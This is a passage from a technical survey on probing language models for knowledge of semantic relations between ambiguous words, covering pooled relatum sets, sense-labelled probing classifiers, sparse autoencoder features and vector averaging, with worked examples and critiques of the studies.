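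One-sense words also make it possible to estimate how much the clearer sense is worth. Only ambiguous words can benefit from it, so the tester can subtract the change for one-sense words from the change for ambiguous words:

value of the clearer sense = (A₁ − A₀) − (U₁ − U₀),

where A is the accuracy on ambiguous words, U is the accuracy on one-sense words, and the subscripts stand for with (1) and without (0) the sentence. Suppose the sentences lower accuracy from 60% to 52% on one-sense words and from 40% to 38% on ambiguous words. The result is −2 − (−8) = 6, so clarifying the sense gained 6 points, though the overall score fell in both groups.

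This calculation assumes that the sentences distract the model equally in both groups. But one-sense words tend to be rarer, and Misra and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of added words depends on the model's confidence without them. The two groups should therefore be similar in word frequency, category and the model's confidence on the question alone.

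## Accepting the answers of every sense: relatum sets

A tester can accept answers that fit any sense of a word instead of adding an example sentence to specify one. Cao and colleagues did this in a study released in December 2024 and published in the journal Language Resources and Evaluation in 2025. They asked language models and people the same questions about six relations between nouns.

### The objections to the earlier methods

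Cao and colleagues call both earlier ways of handling ambiguity "suboptimal". They object that testing only one-sense words limits research to "an artificial subset of all possible words and relations" and leaves far fewer words to test. They reject example sentences because these "empirically harmed the performance of models".

The first objection is a good one, since everyday words tend to have several senses, so a one-sense filter favours rare words. But Cao and colleagues restricted their own words too, in a way that favours common ones. They used only nouns that appear as single units in the vocabularies of all the models they tested, which rules out rare words such as "imaret".

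The second objection is weaker because its evidence comes from one BERT model and because a lower score doesn't in itself make a test worse. Suppose a model has learned that an orange is a fruit but not that orange is a color. It gets a point for "fruit" if the answer key accepts every sense, but loses it if an example sentence about paint shows that the question is about the color. The lower score then better measures what the model knows about the color sense. The actual problem with the SemCor sentences was that they often led BERT to continue the text instead of naming a category.

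### Building the sets

Cao and colleagues made a relatum set for each target word and relation in four steps:

1. They took pairs of related nouns from Hyperlex, a collection of word pairs that people had rated, and from an updated version of the category lists that Hanna and Mareček used. They also reversed the pairs where possible, so that "a building has a wall" gave "a wall is part of a building".
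2. They looked up every sense of the target word in WordNet and added the relata listed for any of those senses.
3. For hypernyms and hyponyms, they also added words two steps away in WordNet.
4. They removed any word that stood in more than one relation to the target word.

The table shows the average number of words in a set before and after this expansion.

| Relation | Example of a probe | Before | After |
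|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | "A robin is a kind of a ..." | 1.2 | 8.9 |
| Hyponymy | "The word bird has a more general meaning than the word ..." | 2.6 | 20.5 |
| Holonymy (the whole) | "A wall is a part of a ..." | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Meronymy (a part) | "A building has a ..." | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Antonymy (the opposite) | "An answer is the opposite of a ..." | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Synonymy (the same meaning) | "An answer is also known as a ..." | 1.1 | 3.0 |

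Cao and colleagues illustrate the second step with "ending". It is a synonym of "termination" in one sense and of "conclusion" in another, so both words go into its set of synonyms.

Because "conclusion" is also a kind of "ending" in another pair of senses, the fourth step removes it from both the synonyms and the hyponyms. A model that answers "conclusion" then gets no credit for a correct synonym, even though Cao and colleagues use this word to show why pooling the senses is useful.

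They need the rule for another of their scores, distinguishability, which measures whether a model ranks words in the relation being tested above words in other relations. After "A wall is a part of a ...", for example, the model should rank "building" and "house" above "arch", which is a part of a wall, and "partition", which is a more general term. A word in two sets would count both for and against the model. But a tester who only wants to know whether an answer is correct doesn't need the rule, because each probe asks about one relation. "Conclusion" could then stay in both sets.

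Cao and colleagues write in a footnote that if they could score each sense separately, they "would be able to leave these relata in, with added profit".

They don't report how many words they removed. A companion study, *Misalignment of Semantic Relation Knowledge between WordNet and Human Intuition* (Cao, Teufel and colleagues, 2024), gives a rough idea. Its participants produced 30,193 different combinations of a target word, a relation and an answer, and WordNet linked the two words by more than one relation in only 456 of them (1.5%). However, this count covers only direct links, and including words two steps away would create more overlaps.

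WordNet can also list a pair under a relation other than the one people have in mind. In the companion study, people gave "night" as the opposite of "day", but WordNet lists "night" as a part of "day", because "day" can also mean a 24-hour period. About 20% of the synonyms that people gave appear in WordNet under a different relation, compared with 4% of the antonyms. Pooling the senses doesn't help in these cases, because the answer isn't in the set for the relation being tested.

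### Soundness and completeness

Cao and colleagues use two scores to judge the answers. Soundness is P@1 with the relatum set as the key. Completeness is the share of the set that appears among the model's top k answers. For a target word with the relatum set Y, they are

soundness = average over prompts of [1 if the first answer is in Y, otherwise 0],

completeness = average over prompts of [number of words from Y in the top k answers / number of words in Y],

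where k is the number of words in Y, or the number of answers if that is smaller. Cao and colleagues then average each score over the target words.

For "orange", take a simplified set that contains only "fruit" and "color", so that k is 2.

| Top two answers | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| fruit, color | 1 | 1 |
| color, fruit | 1 | 1 |
| fruit, vegetable | 1 | 0.5 |
| vegetable, fruit | 0 | 0.5 |
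| vegetable, animal | 0 | 0 |

A model that ranks both correct answers at the top gets full marks whichever comes first, so the 1/n ceiling no longer applies. Hanna and Mareček's WordNet-based score already accepted hypernyms of any sense. Cao and colleagues extend this to five more relations and measure how much of the set a model can produce.

In this example, completeness also shows whether the model's answers cover both senses, because each sense contributes one word to the set. Suppose instead that the set is "fruit", "food", "produce" and "color". A model that answers "fruit, food, produce, vegetable" has a completeness of 0.75 without giving any answer for the color. One that answers "fruit, color, vegetable, animal" covers both senses but scores 0.5.

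The tester could avoid this by recording which sense each accepted word came from. The score would then be the share of senses with at least one accepted word in the top k, which is 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second. WordNet already supplies this information in the second step, but pooling the words discards it.

### Models compared with people

Cao and colleagues combined 40 prompts with about 1,260 different nouns to make 10,507 probes. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and Llama-3, each in two sizes. The newest of these, Llama-3, dates from 2024, so the scores are for models well behind current ones.

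The choice of "a" or "an" before the gap can reveal the answer, so they ran each such probe once with each article and combined the predictions, weighting them by how often each article occurs in American English.

The 48 human participants worked through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Four people answered each probe with up to five nouns. Cao and colleagues pooled their answers and ranked the words by how often people gave them, which produced a list like a model's. The probes gave participants no hint about the intended sense. For "orange", their most common answers were "fruit" and "color", which tied on some prompts, while "fruit" came first on others.

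People had a soundness of 0.90 for antonyms and an average of 0.66 for the other five relations. The best model scored 0.57 for antonyms, and the best scores for the other relations were typically around 0.30. Completeness was lower. For relations other than antonymy, people scored between 0.38 and 0.50, depending on the relation, while the models scored below 0.25.

The comparison with people is the strongest part of the study, because unclear senses affect them as well. If ambiguity were the main reason for the models' low scores, people should have had similar trouble with the same prompts. For most relations, people's soundness was more than twice that of the best model, so most of the gap must have another cause.

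One cause is the wording of the prompts. Soundness is an average over several wordings, some of them unusual, such as "A robin is a subordinate type of a ...". The table shows each model's soundness with the wording that suited it best.

| Model | Hypernyms | Synonyms | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| BERT-large | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
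| RoBERTa-large | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

For antonyms, Llama-3 8B comes close to the human average of 0.90. These scores overstate the models' performance, since Cao and colleagues used the test results to identify the best wording. They still show that much of the gap for antonyms and synonyms depends on the wording of the question. For hypernyms, every model remains below 0.54, the lowest human average for any relation.

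Cao and colleagues also instructed the participants and the models differently, telling the participants to answer with nouns but giving the models only the text to complete. For "An answer is similar to a ...", people's top answers were "response", "reply" and "solution". Llama-3 8B's second choice was "in", and the 70B model ranked "but" above "question". These mistakes don't show what the models had learned about the word "answer".

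Pooling the answers of four people probably also gave a higher score than a single person would have got. The top word on their list was the one that most of the four had given, so one person's slip rarely counted. Pooling helps with ambiguous words too, because one person may think of the fruit and another of the color. But people's lists for hyponyms averaged only about 7.5 words, while the sets averaged 20.5, so people couldn't reach full completeness on the larger sets.

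The sets are incomplete. When asked what a professor is part of, people and all six models answered "university" for six of the seven prompts, but "university" wasn't in the set. In the companion study, WordNet had no direct link of any kind for more than 60% of the pairs that people gave. So the average of 0.66 doesn't mean people were wrong a third of the time.

Gaps in the key could lower the models' scores for the same reason. But people and models shared an average of only 0.31 to 0.51 words per probe from outside the sets. If most of the models' rejected answers had been good ones that WordNet lacks, people would probably have given more of them too.

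### What a pooled key can't show

The method keeps ordinary ambiguous words in the test and leaves the prompt short, so no added text can affect the model's answers. However, soundness doesn't show which sense the model used. A model that has learned only the most frequent sense of every word could score 1 on the whole test. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the less frequent senses, which are the ones it is most likely to lack.

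A larger set also makes a correct answer more likely by chance. A model picking at random from 100 nouns that included the whole set would be right 1.2% of the time with the original hypernym sets and 8.9% with the expanded ones. Words with more senses will usually have larger sets, so soundness may make a model look better on ambiguous words than on others. Making each sense a separate item creates the opposite bias.

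Set size doesn't explain the differences between relations, since antonyms have the smallest sets and the highest scores. It could still affect scores within a relation. Cao and colleagues found mostly weak correlations, below 0.30, between scores and word frequency. They didn't report correlations with the number of senses or set size, though they had the data for both.

They expected soundness to be generally higher than the accuracy in earlier studies, because any word in the set counts, but BERT's was not. BERT-base reached only 0.22 on hypernyms even with its best prompt, whereas in Hanna and Mareček's study a model of the same size gave the single expected answer for 30.3% of the words after "A(n) x is a ...". The two studies used different words and different versions of BERT, so the comparison doesn't show that the larger answer key made the test harder, only that a reader can't convert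 a score under one key into a score under the other.

The two-step limit is another weak point. For "sugar maple", the rule would leave out "plant", which is three steps up, after "maple" and "tree". *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) uses the same limit, citing earlier research that found people consider pairs within two steps the most intuitive.

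The companion study gives less support for a sharp limit. There, the number of steps between a word and its hypernym had almost no correlation with how often people named that hypernym (−0.09). Of the hypernyms people gave, 1,895 had only an indirect link to the word in WordNet, and 1,541 of these were two to four steps up. The two-step limit therefore probably rejects some answers that come naturally to people.

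### Why antonyms scored so well

The high scores for antonyms don't seem to come from the relatum sets. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms in the internal vectors of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They too found antonyms the easiest relation for all three models, and synonyms the hardest.

But a correct antonym may not show that the model has understood the question. In their 2025 study of antonyms, Cao and colleagues counted how often related words occur in the same sentence in a large collection of American English. Among nouns, 99% of antonym pairs occurred together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 75% of pairs in which one word is a hypernym of the other. Antonyms were also closer together, an average of 15 words apart instead of 26. A model could therefore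 complete "A day is the opposite of a ..." with "night" just because the two words often appear together.

The masked models, BERT and RoBERTa, also tended to give antonyms when the prompt was for something else. After "An answer is similar to a ...", a prompt for a synonym, all four ranked "question" first. A model with this tendency scores well on antonym prompts even if it would give the same answer to almost any prompt about the same word.

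Distinguishability is meant to expose this, and the models did much worse than people on this measure, a difference that soundness scores alone would miss. On average across success thresholds, people distinguished 21.3 of the 30 ordered pairs of relations, while the models distinguished between 7.5 and 12.3.

### Finding out which sense an answer belongs to

In the companion study, Cao and colleagues write that they also couldn't identify which sense of a word the human participants had in mind, and that this made the results hard to interpret. They suggest giving participants a context that specifies the sense before asking the question. This is essentially the method they reject for models in the main study.

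They also suggest having participants write an example sentence for each answer. Someone who answers "color" for "orange" might write about a wall, and someone who answers "fruit" might write about breakfast. The sentence comes after the answer, so it can't distract anyone from the question.

The same approach would suit current models. The tester could keep the bare prompt and the pooled key, then ask the model for a sentence that uses the target word in the sense that fits its answer. Current models can follow that instruction, although BERT can't. A model might write a sentence that fits its answer without having used that sense to find the answer, so the tester should use the sentence only to label the answer. If the model gives only "fruit" and a sentence about breakfast, the tester still has to ask separately about the color.

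## Taking the word's vector from sense-labelled sentences

An example sentence before a question can distract a model from answering it. A probing classifier avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to answer a question. The sentence only gives the word a context, and the tester reads the word's vector from the model. If annotators have labelled the sense of the word in that sentence, the tester also knows which sense the vector should represent.

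The procedure is otherwise the same as in the classifier test by Ravichander and colleagues. For the pair "orange" and "color", the tester takes a sentence in which annotators labelled "orange" as the color, and another that uses "color" in the matching sense. The vectors from these sentences fit the relation the classifier has to predict, so the tester can include ambiguous words, which Ravichander and colleagues had to leave out.

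### Hypernyms from WordNet's definitions

Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) took the sentences for *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* from the Princeton WordNet Gloss Corpus, which labels the words in WordNet's definitions with their senses. This gave them 34,371 senses and 230,215 pairs of a sense and one of its hypernyms, direct or several steps up.

They added an unrelated third concept to each pair, such as "poodle" and "dog". The three concepts made six ordered pairs, of which only "poodle, dog" counted as correct. "Dog, poodle" was wrong, so the classifier had to get the direction right. The classifier was a small neural network, and none of the concepts in the test set appeared in its training data.

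The table shows F1 for some of the models, where 1 is again a perfect score.

| Source of the vectors | F1 |
|---|---|
| word2vec (fixed vectors) | 0.77 |
| GloVe (fixed vectors) | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.79 |
| T5-small | 0.82 |
| BERT-base | 0.82 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.84 |

When Aspillaga and colleagues replaced the vectors with random ones, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the network wasn't just memorising the training pairs. But the task was fairly easy, because the third concept came from a distant part of WordNet and was in four of the five wrong pairs. The classifier could reject most of them because the words had little in common. Ravichander and colleagues took their wrong hypernyms from the same broad group as the right ones, which probably helps explain why their classifier reached only 58% accuracy on new words. Fixed vectors, which ignore the sentence, also came within about six points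 of BERT.

The more useful result is that, for the models that take the sentence as input, F1 hardly changed with the number of senses a word has or the rarity of the labelled sense. Both affected F1 for the fixed vectors. This is consistent with labelled sentences solving the problem of ambiguity.

Aspillaga and colleagues suggest a less welcome explanation, that these models may rely more on the context than on the word itself. This fits their results for taxonomic groups, such as genera and families of animals, where F1 was 0.69 for word2vec but only 0.48 for BERT and 0.30 for GPT-2. Many of the sentences would have made just as much sense with another concept in place of the target.

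Definitions also tend to begin with a more general term, so the vector for "bird" may come from the opening words of a definition of a particular kind of bird. The classifier could then learn to recognise general terms by their place in a definition. Aspillaga and colleagues made this clue less useful by balancing, where possible, how often each concept served as the more general and the more specific member of a pair.

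A classifier can score well on pairs and still produce a poor hierarchy. When its predictions were used to rebuild a 46-concept part of WordNet, the best result, from BERT, was an average of 49 edits away from the real tree, compared with 59 for word2vec.

### A classifier with nothing to train

*Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?* (Lin and Ng, 2022) uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights to train, to keep the classifier from learning the task by itself. It joins BERT's vectors for the two words end to end, finds the most similar pair among the labelled examples and copies that pair's label.

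The sentences were the usage examples that WordNet gives for some senses. Lin and Ng picked chains of three senses in which each is a kind of the next, such as "humanoid", "automaton" and "artifact". The 1,665 chains gave 4,995 correct pairs, and they added 4,995 unrelated pairs. They tested on 3,996 pairs and used the rest as labelled examples.

The classifier's accuracy was 72.6% overall and 65.2% on the correct pairs. When it accepted two linked pairs, such as "humanoid, automaton" and "automaton, artifact", it also accepted the pair that follows from them, here "humanoid, artifact", 82.4% of the time. Lin and Ng conclude that BERT cannot make logically consistent predictions.

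The classifier is too crude to support a conclusion about logic. If w and v are the vectors of one pair and w′ and v′ those of another, the squared distance between the joined vectors is

d² = |w − w′|² + |v − v′|².

The distance compares first words with first words and second words with second words, but never the two words of a pair with each other. A pair can pass because its second word resembles the hypernyms among the labelled examples. The second word can provide this clue because it is always the more general one in the correct pairs but not in the unrelated ones. This may also explain much of the 82.4%, because "humanoid, artifact" takes its first word from one accepted pair and its second word from the other.

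### When the vector follows the sentence

A word's vector from a labelled sentence reflects the rest of the sentence as well as the word's sense. Garcia (2021), in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, measured this effect by changing only one word in a sentence. In "We're going to the airport by coach", replacing "coach" with "bus" keeps the meaning, while replacing it with "bicycle" changes it.

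Each test item consists of three words, each in a sentence. Two have the same sense and one has a different sense. A model succeeds if the cosine between the vectors of the two matching words is higher than the other two cosines, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table shows the English results for BERT and for FastText's fixed vectors.

| Two words that match, and the odd one out | Sentences | BERT | FastText |
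|---|---|---|---|
| "coach" (bus), "coach" (bus); "coach" (trainer) | all different | 98.1% | 30.8% |
| "coach" (bus), "bus"; "trainer" | all different | 81.0% | 55.2% |
| "coach" (bus), "bus"; "coach" (trainer) | all different | 75.8% | 3.3% |
| "coach" (bus), "bus"; "bicycle" | the odd one out shares a sentence with a matching word | 44.1% | 57.4% |

BERT does very well when the sentences differ, but does worse than fixed vectors when the odd word appears in the same context as one of the others. For example, it failed to place "match" close to "game" when the third sentence was "He was watching a football stadium", which differs from the sentence for "match" by a single word. The English test is small, with only 68 items in the last row, but the average over English, Spanish, Portuguese and Galician was similar, at 42% for BERT and 64% for FastText.

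This makes the 98.1% harder to interpret. Sentences about buses and sentences about trainers share the word "coach" but differ in many other words, and BERT may separate the two senses largely by those other words. A relation classifier could also rely on the surrounding words. If the sentences for "orange" and "color" are both about decorating, the two words' vectors may look related whatever the words are.

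### Six relations in SemCor

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, July 2026), several of the researchers behind the relatum sets tried to separate the word's contribution from the sentence's. They tested the same six relations between nouns as before. They had been unable to score each sense separately with prompts, but they could with labelled sentences.

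They started from the nouns in SemCor and dropped names, abbreviations and multiword terms. They also dropped nouns at the start of a sentence, because a causal model would have no context for them. This left 68,228 noun occurrences covering 10,409 senses. For each pair of senses that WordNet links, they combined occurrences of one with occurrences of the other. They could therefore combine an occurrence of "orange" with one of "color" only if the SemCor label for "orange" was the color sense.

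Each combination is a triplet of a target word, a relation and a relatum.

| Relation | Pairs of senses | Triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 3,571 | 769,979 |
| Hyponymy | 3,573 | 753,224 |
| Holonymy (the whole) | 353 | 186,536 |
| Meronymy (a part) | 354 | 205,049 |
| Synonymy | 1,637 | 194,674 |
| Antonymy | 137 | 95,066 |
| Indirect hypernymy and hyponymy, for testing only | 40,085 | 6,880,898 |

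The study's headline figure of over 6.8 million triplets is in the last row. Another 500,000 triplets contain unrelated words. These totals make the data look more varied than they are, because the antonym triplets come from only 137 pairs of senses, an average of almost 700 triplets per pair.

Cao and colleagues took more care than the earlier studies to remove shortcuts. They excluded pairs whose words occur in the same sentence and kept each pair in only one order, so that the classifier never saw both "robin, bird" and "bird, robin" in training. No word appeared in both the training and test data, even in a different form.

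The vectors came from the final layers of Llama 3.1 8B (causal), ModernBERT-large (masked) and LLaDA-8B (diffusion). LLaDA-8B learned to fill in gaps, like a masked model, but it can also write whole texts by filling in gaps over several rounds. FastText was again the baseline.

### How the bilinear score works

A linear classifier on two joined vectors can only give each word a score and add the two, so it can't respond to how the words fit together. Cao and colleagues used a score that multiplies the vectors instead:

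score of relation r = e_wᵀ W_r e_v.

Here e_w and e_v are the vectors of the target word and the relatum, and W_r is a square matrix of weights that the classifier learns for relation r. To score the relation, the classifier multiplies every number in e_w by every number in e_v, multiplies each product by the matching weight in W_r and adds up the results. The softmax function then turns the scores of all the relations into probabilities.

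Suppose each vector has two numbers, with (2, 1) for "robin" and (1, 2) for "bird". The table for hypernymy has a 1 in the first row and second column and zeros elsewhere, so the score is the target's first number times the relatum's second. The table for hyponymy has its 1 in the second row and first column, and the table for unrelated words has only zeros.

| Target, relatum | Hypernymy | Hyponymy | Unrelated | Most probable relation |
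|---|---|---|---|---|
| "robin", "bird" | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | hypernymy (0.94) |
| "bird", "robin" | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 | hyponymy (0.94) |

Swapping the words reverses the prediction, as it should. For a given target word, the hypernymy table defines a direction in the vector space, and words far along it get a high score. For "robin" in this example, those are the words with a large second number. The classifier thus tests whether a word's hypernyms lie together in one region, apart from its parts, opposites and so on.

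The classifier's formula is simple, but because Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers, each relation's table has about 16.8 million weights. To check how well the classifier does without any information from the model, Cao and colleagues retrained it on random vectors and subtracted that score from its score on the model's vectors.

### Results by relation

The table gives F1 after this subtraction. A score of 0 means that the model's vectors were no better than random ones.

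| Relation | Llama (causal) | ModernBERT (masked) | LLaDA (diffusion) | FastText (fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Hyponymy | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Holonymy | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Meronymy | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonymy | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Unrelated | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

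The classifier was best at recognising unrelated words. Llama did best on the four relations that have a direction, but none of the language models did well on synonyms or antonyms. Antonyms had been by far the easiest relation in the prompt study. One likely reason for the difference is that antonyms often appear together in text, which helps much less when the two vectors come from separate sentences and the classifier has seen neither word before.

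Llama's lead isn't good evidence that causal models are better in general. Llama has about 20 times as many parameters as ModernBERT, and Cao and colleagues note that it was trained on more text than LLaDA. Its classifier also has 16 times as many weights as ModernBERT's, though LLaDA's classifier is just as large and did worse than Llama's.

Small differences between relations mean little because subtracting the random-vector score affects them unequally. Before the subtraction, Llama scored 0.49 on hypernymy and 0.32 on holonymy. Random vectors evidently scored about 0.24 and 0.05, so holonymy comes out slightly ahead in the table. The highest possible score after subtraction also differs, at about 0.76 for hypernymy and 0.95 for holonymy.

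Two further tests gave weak results. The first was of direction, and a triplet counted only if the classifier got it right in both orders. The best score was 0.18, for Llama on hypernymy. For the second, the classifier was trained on direct hypernyms only and tested on indirect ones. Llama scored 0.15 and ModernBERT 0.11, but LLaDA and FastText did slightly worse than random vectors. Scores fell as the number of steps between the words grew.

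Llama may still know how the words are related, despite these low scores. Diera and Scherp tested the same model without sense labels, but put both words into one short text, such as "The word dog relates to animal". In the best layer for each relation, a simple classifier was right for 98% of antonyms, 84% of hyponyms, 75% of hypernyms and 74% of synonyms. These figures aren't directly comparable with F1, and they also used equal numbers of pairs per relation and included verbs and adjectives. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a model can work out how two words are related when it processes them together, even if their separate vectors don't show it.

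The form of the score may also matter. Aspillaga and colleagues couldn't recover WordNet's structure with linear methods and needed a neural network. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that relations could have a more complex geometry than their classifier can detect.

### Separating the word from the sentence

To find out where the information comes from, Cao and colleagues removed either the word or its context, trained new classifiers and measured the change in F1.

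In ModernBERT and LLaDA, the word can be removed by putting a mask in its place. In Llama, they instead used the vector of the preceding word, which the model computes before it reaches the target word. To remove the context, they changed the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each word's vector takes from the others. They tested one version in which each word attended only to itself, and another in which it attended equally to every word, so that relevant words had no more influence than the rest.

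The table shows the average change in F1 from each kind of removal.

| Relation | Llama: word | Llama: context | ModernBERT: word | ModernBERT: context | LLaDA: word | LLaDA: context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Hyponymy | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Holonymy | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Meronymy | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
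| Synonymy | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Antonymy | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.01 | −0.06 |

With Llama, losing the word did more harm than losing the context for every relation, whereas the other two models were harmed more by losing the context. This is probably partly because Llama, as a causal model, has less context to lose.

The results for ModernBERT and LLaDA are a problem for anyone testing knowledge of a word sense. Hiding the word made little difference for parts and wholes, so the classifier must have been getting much of its information from the rest of the sentence. Cao and colleagues give an example from SemCor in which one sentence is about equipment "in the school gyms" and another is about some areas that "contain buildings". The surrounding words suggest a physical structure in both cases, which could help the classifier link "gym" to "building"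 even with both words hidden.

However, a masked model's vector for a hidden word partly reflects the model's guess at that word. The table therefore counts as context anything the sentence reveals about the word's identity. The experiment doesn't separate this information from clues that come only from the topic.

For indirect hypernyms, by contrast, removing the word lowered Llama's score by 0.24, while disturbing the context raised it by 0.07. The sentences around "gym" and "object" have little in common, so the context may mislead the classifier about such distant pairs.

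As with prompts, using a sentence for the wrong sense would be a more direct check. If the classifier still accepts "orange, color" when the vector for "orange" comes from a sentence about juice, the sense label contributed little to the score.

### The limits of labelled text

The method needs sentences with sense labels, but few exist. *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) estimates that SemCor covers about 22,000 words, less than 15% of those in WordNet. According to *You Shall Know the Most Frequent Sense by the Company it Keeps* (2018), a word in SemCor has 11 labelled occurrences on average. The median is two, and a word with two occurrences can have examples of at most two senses.

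The Gloss Corpus covers more than 59,000 senses, but *A Short Survey on Sense-Annotated Corpora* (2018) notes that people assigned only 330,499 of its labels and software added the rest. WordNet also lacks usage examples for many senses. On the paths that Lin and Ng sampled, only 46% of the senses had one. The figure was only 17% in the more general half of each path, which contains the senses that a test of hypernyms needs most.

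Common senses also get most of the examples. Cao and colleagues combined individual occurrences, so a sense that appears 50 times in SemCor contributes far more triplets than one that appears once. A model could therefore score well while failing on rare senses, unless the tester averages over senses first. SemCor's texts date from before the 1970s, so senses such as the computer mouse are missing.

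Language models may make labelled text less scarce. Philippov and colleagues had models relabel all 226,036 labelled words in SemCor and kept the original label beside each new one. A tester could run the same probe with each set of labels to see whether the results change. Models could also label recent text, though a tester would want people to check the rare senses, where models still make more mistakes.

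### Whether single features separate senses

A classifier draws on all the numbers in a vector at once. If a single component of the vector stood for each sense, a tester could simply look at which one was active. Researchers look for such components with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's vector x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + f_M d_M.

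Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is its strength, which is zero for most features. Training rewards the network for reproducing x accurately and penalises it for using many or strong features. A typical dictionary for GPT-2's vectors of 768 numbers has 24,576 features.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether these features distinguish word senses. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in "the space between his teeth". The table shows how often the word's strongest feature was the same in both sentences, for three publicly available autoencoders.

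| Model | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% |

Ideally, the first figure would be 100% and the second 0%. For Pythia and Gemma, the strongest feature hardly depended on the meaning.

The test may be too strict. Many of the meanings in this kind of dataset are close, and Garcia notes that even people reach only about 80% on it. The strongest feature may also be unrelated to meaning, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the strongest feature favoured continuations such as "oons", "istics" and "park". These form "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark", which suggests that the feature is about spelling, although Minegishi and colleagues connect "park" with social gatherings.

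A different training method may help separate a word's senses. In one example from *MetaSAEs* (2026), an ordinary autoencoder had a single feature for both cookies in recipes and cookies on websites. An autoencoder trained with a penalty on features that other features can replace had a separate feature for each. A sense could still be spread over many features, however. To shift a classifier's judgment about a relation in Llama 3.1 8B, Diera and Scherp changed 256 features at a time.

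## Averaging or clustering a word's vectors over many sentences

Few sentences come with sense labels, but averaging and clustering don't need them, so a tester can use ordinary text, which is almost unlimited. To get vectors for "bat", for example, a tester can run 100 sentences containing the word through the model. The simplest way to use the 100 vectors is to average them. The tester can instead sort them into groups, called clusters, and keep one vector per cluster, hoping that each cluster corresponds to a sense.

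### A worked example with "bat"

Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, and that six sentences give these vectors for "bat":

| What the sentences are about | Vectors | Average |
|---|---|---|
| the animal | (8, 1), (9, 2), (10, 0) | (9, 1) |
| the piece of sports equipment | (1, 8), (2, 9), (0, 10) | (1, 9) |
| all six together | | (5, 5) |

The overall average, (5, 5), isn't near any of the six vectors. Its cosine similarity with the average for either sense is 0.78, but with an unrelated word at (6, 6) it would be 1.

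The usual clustering method is K-means, where K is the number of clusters:

1. The tester chooses K and picks K starting points, called centres.
2. The program assigns each vector to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average of its vectors, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

With K = 2, a bad start could, for example, put both centres on animal vectors, (10, 0) and (8, 1). The first round then puts (10, 0) in one cluster and the other five vectors in the second, whose centre moves to (4, 6). In the next round, (8, 1) and (9, 2) are closer to (10, 0), so they join its cluster. The centres move to (9, 1) and (1, 9), the averages for the two senses.

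A two-dimensional diagram makes averaging look worse than it is. If the vectors for two senses are equally long and at right angles, their average has a cosine of 0.71 with each. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most unrelated words could be nearly at right angles to both senses, so the average might still be closer to words related to either sense than to the rest of the vocabulary.

The average also depends on how often each sense occurs, which is a harder problem to fix. If nine sentences in ten were about the animal, the average would be (8.2, 1.8), and its cosine would be 0.99 with the animal sense and 0.32 with the other. A probe using this vector would test almost only the animal sense.

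### Isolated words and averages

In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) wanted a single BERT vector for each word so that they could compare BERT with fixed vectors such as FastText's. They either gave BERT the word alone or averaged the word's vectors over 10 or 100 sentences. They did this for the 100,000 most frequent words in each of six languages (English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish), mainly using a separate BERT model for each language.

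They used the vectors for five tasks: judging how similar two words are, solving analogies, translating words, finding documents in another language, and predicting the relation between two words. The last is closest to the probes discussed so far. A classifier had to decide whether two words were synonyms, antonyms, a word and its hypernym, a part and its whole, or unrelated.

All the scores below run from 0 to 1. Each is the best result from several choices of BERT's layers.

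| Task | Word alone | Average of 10 sentences | Average of 100 sentences | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, English | 0.718 | 0.722 | 0.721 | 0.660 |
| Relations, German | 0.679 | 0.682 | 0.680 | 0.601 |
| Translating words, 10 language pairs | 0.401 | 0.407 | 0.410 | 0.448 |
| Finding documents, 6 language pairs | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.148 |

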